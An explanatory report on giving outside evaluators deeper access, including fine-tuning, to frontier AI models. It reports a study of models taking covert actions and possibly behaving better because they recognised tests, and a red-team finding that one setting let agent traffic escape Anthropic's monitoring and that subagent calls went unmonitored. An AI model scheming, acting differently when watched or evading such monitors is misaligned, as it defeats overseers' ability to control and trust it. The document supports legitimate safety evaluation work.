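Developers also publish studies that outsiders could not have run. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study conducted with Apollo Research. The researchers measured how often models took covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

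An outsider can question the design of such a study, run similar tests on the released models and try the same training on an open-weight model. They can't examine the specially trained versions or find out how many other training runs the company tried. This limitation matters here because OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. Working out how much of the improvement came from that would take further experiments on the trained models. Apollo's involvement gives readers more reason to trust the figures, but it doesn't let anyone else repeat the work.

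Some companies let a reviewer see the evidence behind a report. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. METR says Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for the first. A later review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access is much better than reading only the public version, but the reviewer still depends on what the company measured.

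Reviewers with direct access to the systems find weaknesses that documents wouldn't show. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recount that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it escaped monitoring entirely. The monitoring also missed every call from an agent to a subordinate agent. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

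Researchers with hands-on access may still be unable to answer some questions. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. About 10% of the agents' activity was also missing from the transcripts, though the investigators could still describe much of what the agents had done.

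Outside researchers now fairly often get access to unreleased models, though without permission to fine-tune them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning. The companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Testing internal models gives better lower bounds on capabilities than testing the public versions would, and it covers models customers may never see.

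### Proposals for wider access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues build on earlier proposals for "structured access", including Bucknall and Trager (2023) and Casper and colleagues (2024). Structured access gives researchers a controlled interface that allows deeper study than an ordinary account but guards against misuse. Casper and colleagues argued that testing a model only through its answers is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks and backdoors.

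The January 2026 paper sorts access to a model into three kinds:

| Kind of access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model and read its answers, perhaps with its reasoning, on checkpoints or helpful-only versions |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on any data, see the probabilities of output tokens and view some internal activity |
| White-box | Also see and change all internal activity, and fine-tune with a training objective of their own |

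Fine-tuning therefore counts as grey-box access when researchers upload data of their choice, and as white-box access when they choose the loss. The paper recommends black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box for a significant jump in ability, and white-box for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. Under this scheme, a company should let outsiders fine-tune a clearly stronger model before launching it.

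In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor still has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

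Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals and training processes in proportion to the audit's scope, without singling out fine-tuning. An evaluator with full fine-tuning access could still reach only a low level of assurance, because the company might have supplied the wrong checkpoint. The two papers are therefore best read together, since one covers the tools and the other covers whether to trust the results.

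Charnock, Williams and colleagues would shift the burden of proof from evaluators to companies. Evaluators would start with the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and would get anything else they requested unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. This rule would give evaluators fine-tuning access even if it didn't mention fine-tuning, since senior alignment researchers train models as part of their work.

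All three proposals are mainly for professional evaluators. For everyone else, the closest thing to help is Brundage and colleagues' call for safe harbours, which are legal protections for safety research done in good faith. These would protect people who already have a way to study a model, but wouldn't give anyone else a way to do so.

### Training a model without receiving its weights

Fine-tuning access doesn't require handing over a model, as the vendors' own fine-tuning services show. The same arrangement can support a training objective of the researcher's own. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, which stay fixed, and $\phi$ the numbers in a small adapter. The researcher sends an input $x$ and an answer $y$. The company's server runs the model and returns the log-probability of each token in the answer:

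$$\ell_t = \log p_{\theta,\phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

On their own computer, the researcher calculates any loss $L$ that depends on these numbers, and works out how much it would change if each one changed: $c_t = \partial L / \partial \ell_t$. They send back only the list of $c_t$. By the chain rule, the server can then compute

$$\nabla_\phi L = \sum_t c_t\, \nabla_\phi\, \ell_t$$

and update the adapter. For ordinary supervised fine-tuning, every $c_t$ is −1, which makes each token of the answer more likely. Setting them to +1 trains the model away from the answer. For a simple form of reinforcement fine-tuning, $c_t$ is the average score minus the score of this answer, so answers that beat the average become more likely. The researcher never sees $\theta$, $\phi$ or the gradient.

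This interface can't handle an objective that involves the model's internal activity, such as the circuit breaking used to make tougher password locks. For those, a researcher would have to work on the company's premises or submit code for the company to run. The interface also exposes log-probabilities, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite work that used these to infer details of a model's architecture, including its size. The company would slow this down by returning values only for the submitted tokens and limiting the number of requests.

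Cryptographic tools could eventually let a researcher use confidential data on a confidential model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. A secure enclave, for example, is a sealed part of a computer whose owner can't see what runs inside it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think such tools still have to become more efficient for large computations. A much simpler first step is for the researcher to write a test and the developer to run it on its own checkpoints. The researcher could also supply data for the developer to train on, but would have to trust the developer to carry out the training as agreed.

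### Objections and replies

Safety researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning access would be expensive to provide. The training itself is cheap. It takes about three times as much computation as having the model read the same text, so training on 3,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each costs about as much as reading nine million tokens, or \$45 at \$5 per million. For comparison, METR and Redwood's AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts cost roughly \$400,000 in API credits. Reinforcement fine-tuning costs more because the model has to generate many answers, but the evaluator could pay for it.

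Some people expect giving outside researchers fine-tuning access to be expensive because of the engineering and the cost of running the tuned model afterwards, especially if the company hasn't set up adapters. Others reply that companies constantly fine-tune models for their own safety research, so they must already have most of the software. Outsiders can't see how well that software would work for external users.

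The history of the commercial services mostly favours the optimists. OpenAI got as far as a private test of fine-tuning for GPT-5, and Google keeps adding newer models to its service. But Google adds each model several months after its release, which suggests that supporting a new model may take substantial work. A service for a few evaluators would need much less than a commercial product, because it could do without billing, guaranteed speed and an interface for beginners.

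Leaks are a more serious objection. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model learns which data breaks its safeguards, which would be useful to an attacker. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally carry ideas between them. Attackers have already targeted one evaluator. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reply that companies can use confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, and logs of everything an evaluator does. Working on the company's own devices, as METR does at Anthropic, also keeps the most sensitive material off the evaluator's systems.

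An evaluator could also **misuse** the model, for instance by removing its refusals and using it to help with a cyberattack. Screening the training data would undermine the evaluation, since an evaluator may need harmful examples to find out what the model can do. Vetting works better for six evaluators than for thousands of customers. The company can also log every request and delete the adapter when the evaluation ends.

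**Staff time** is harder to dismiss. Somebody has to draw up agreements, set up accounts and answer questions, and the people who can do this are usually busy with the next release. Visits can also take longer than expected. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and needed six. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a dedicated liaison. Tests on checkpoints can run during training, so they needn't delay a release. A self-serve tool would take less staff time per study than an embedded team does and would serve far more researchers.

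A company may also worry, less respectably, that outsiders will find something embarrassing. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, citing trade secrets. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting trade secrets or avoiding embarrassment, because a detail about training can be both commercially valuable and relevant to risk. In some agreements, both companies now let the evaluator say publicly that a redaction weakened a conclusion, which is a sensible compromise.

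### What the EU code and Illinois require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, and to giving those evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, it calls for at least 20 business days. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week.

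The code is much vaguer on access. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They interpret "state of the art" as grey-box access, which includes fine-tuning on custom data. As they describe it, the code gives outside evaluators no specific right to fine-tune, and a company could argue that a helpful-only model and some token probabilities are enough.

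In negotiations, an evaluator may find AEF-1 more useful, a voluntary standard that Transluce will use to document its work at OpenAI. It calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristic under evaluation. If an evaluator wants to measure the most a model could do after further training, prompting access isn't enough.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Neither requirement, as quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, mentions access to a model, so a developer could apparently meet both without letting anyone outside the company train one.
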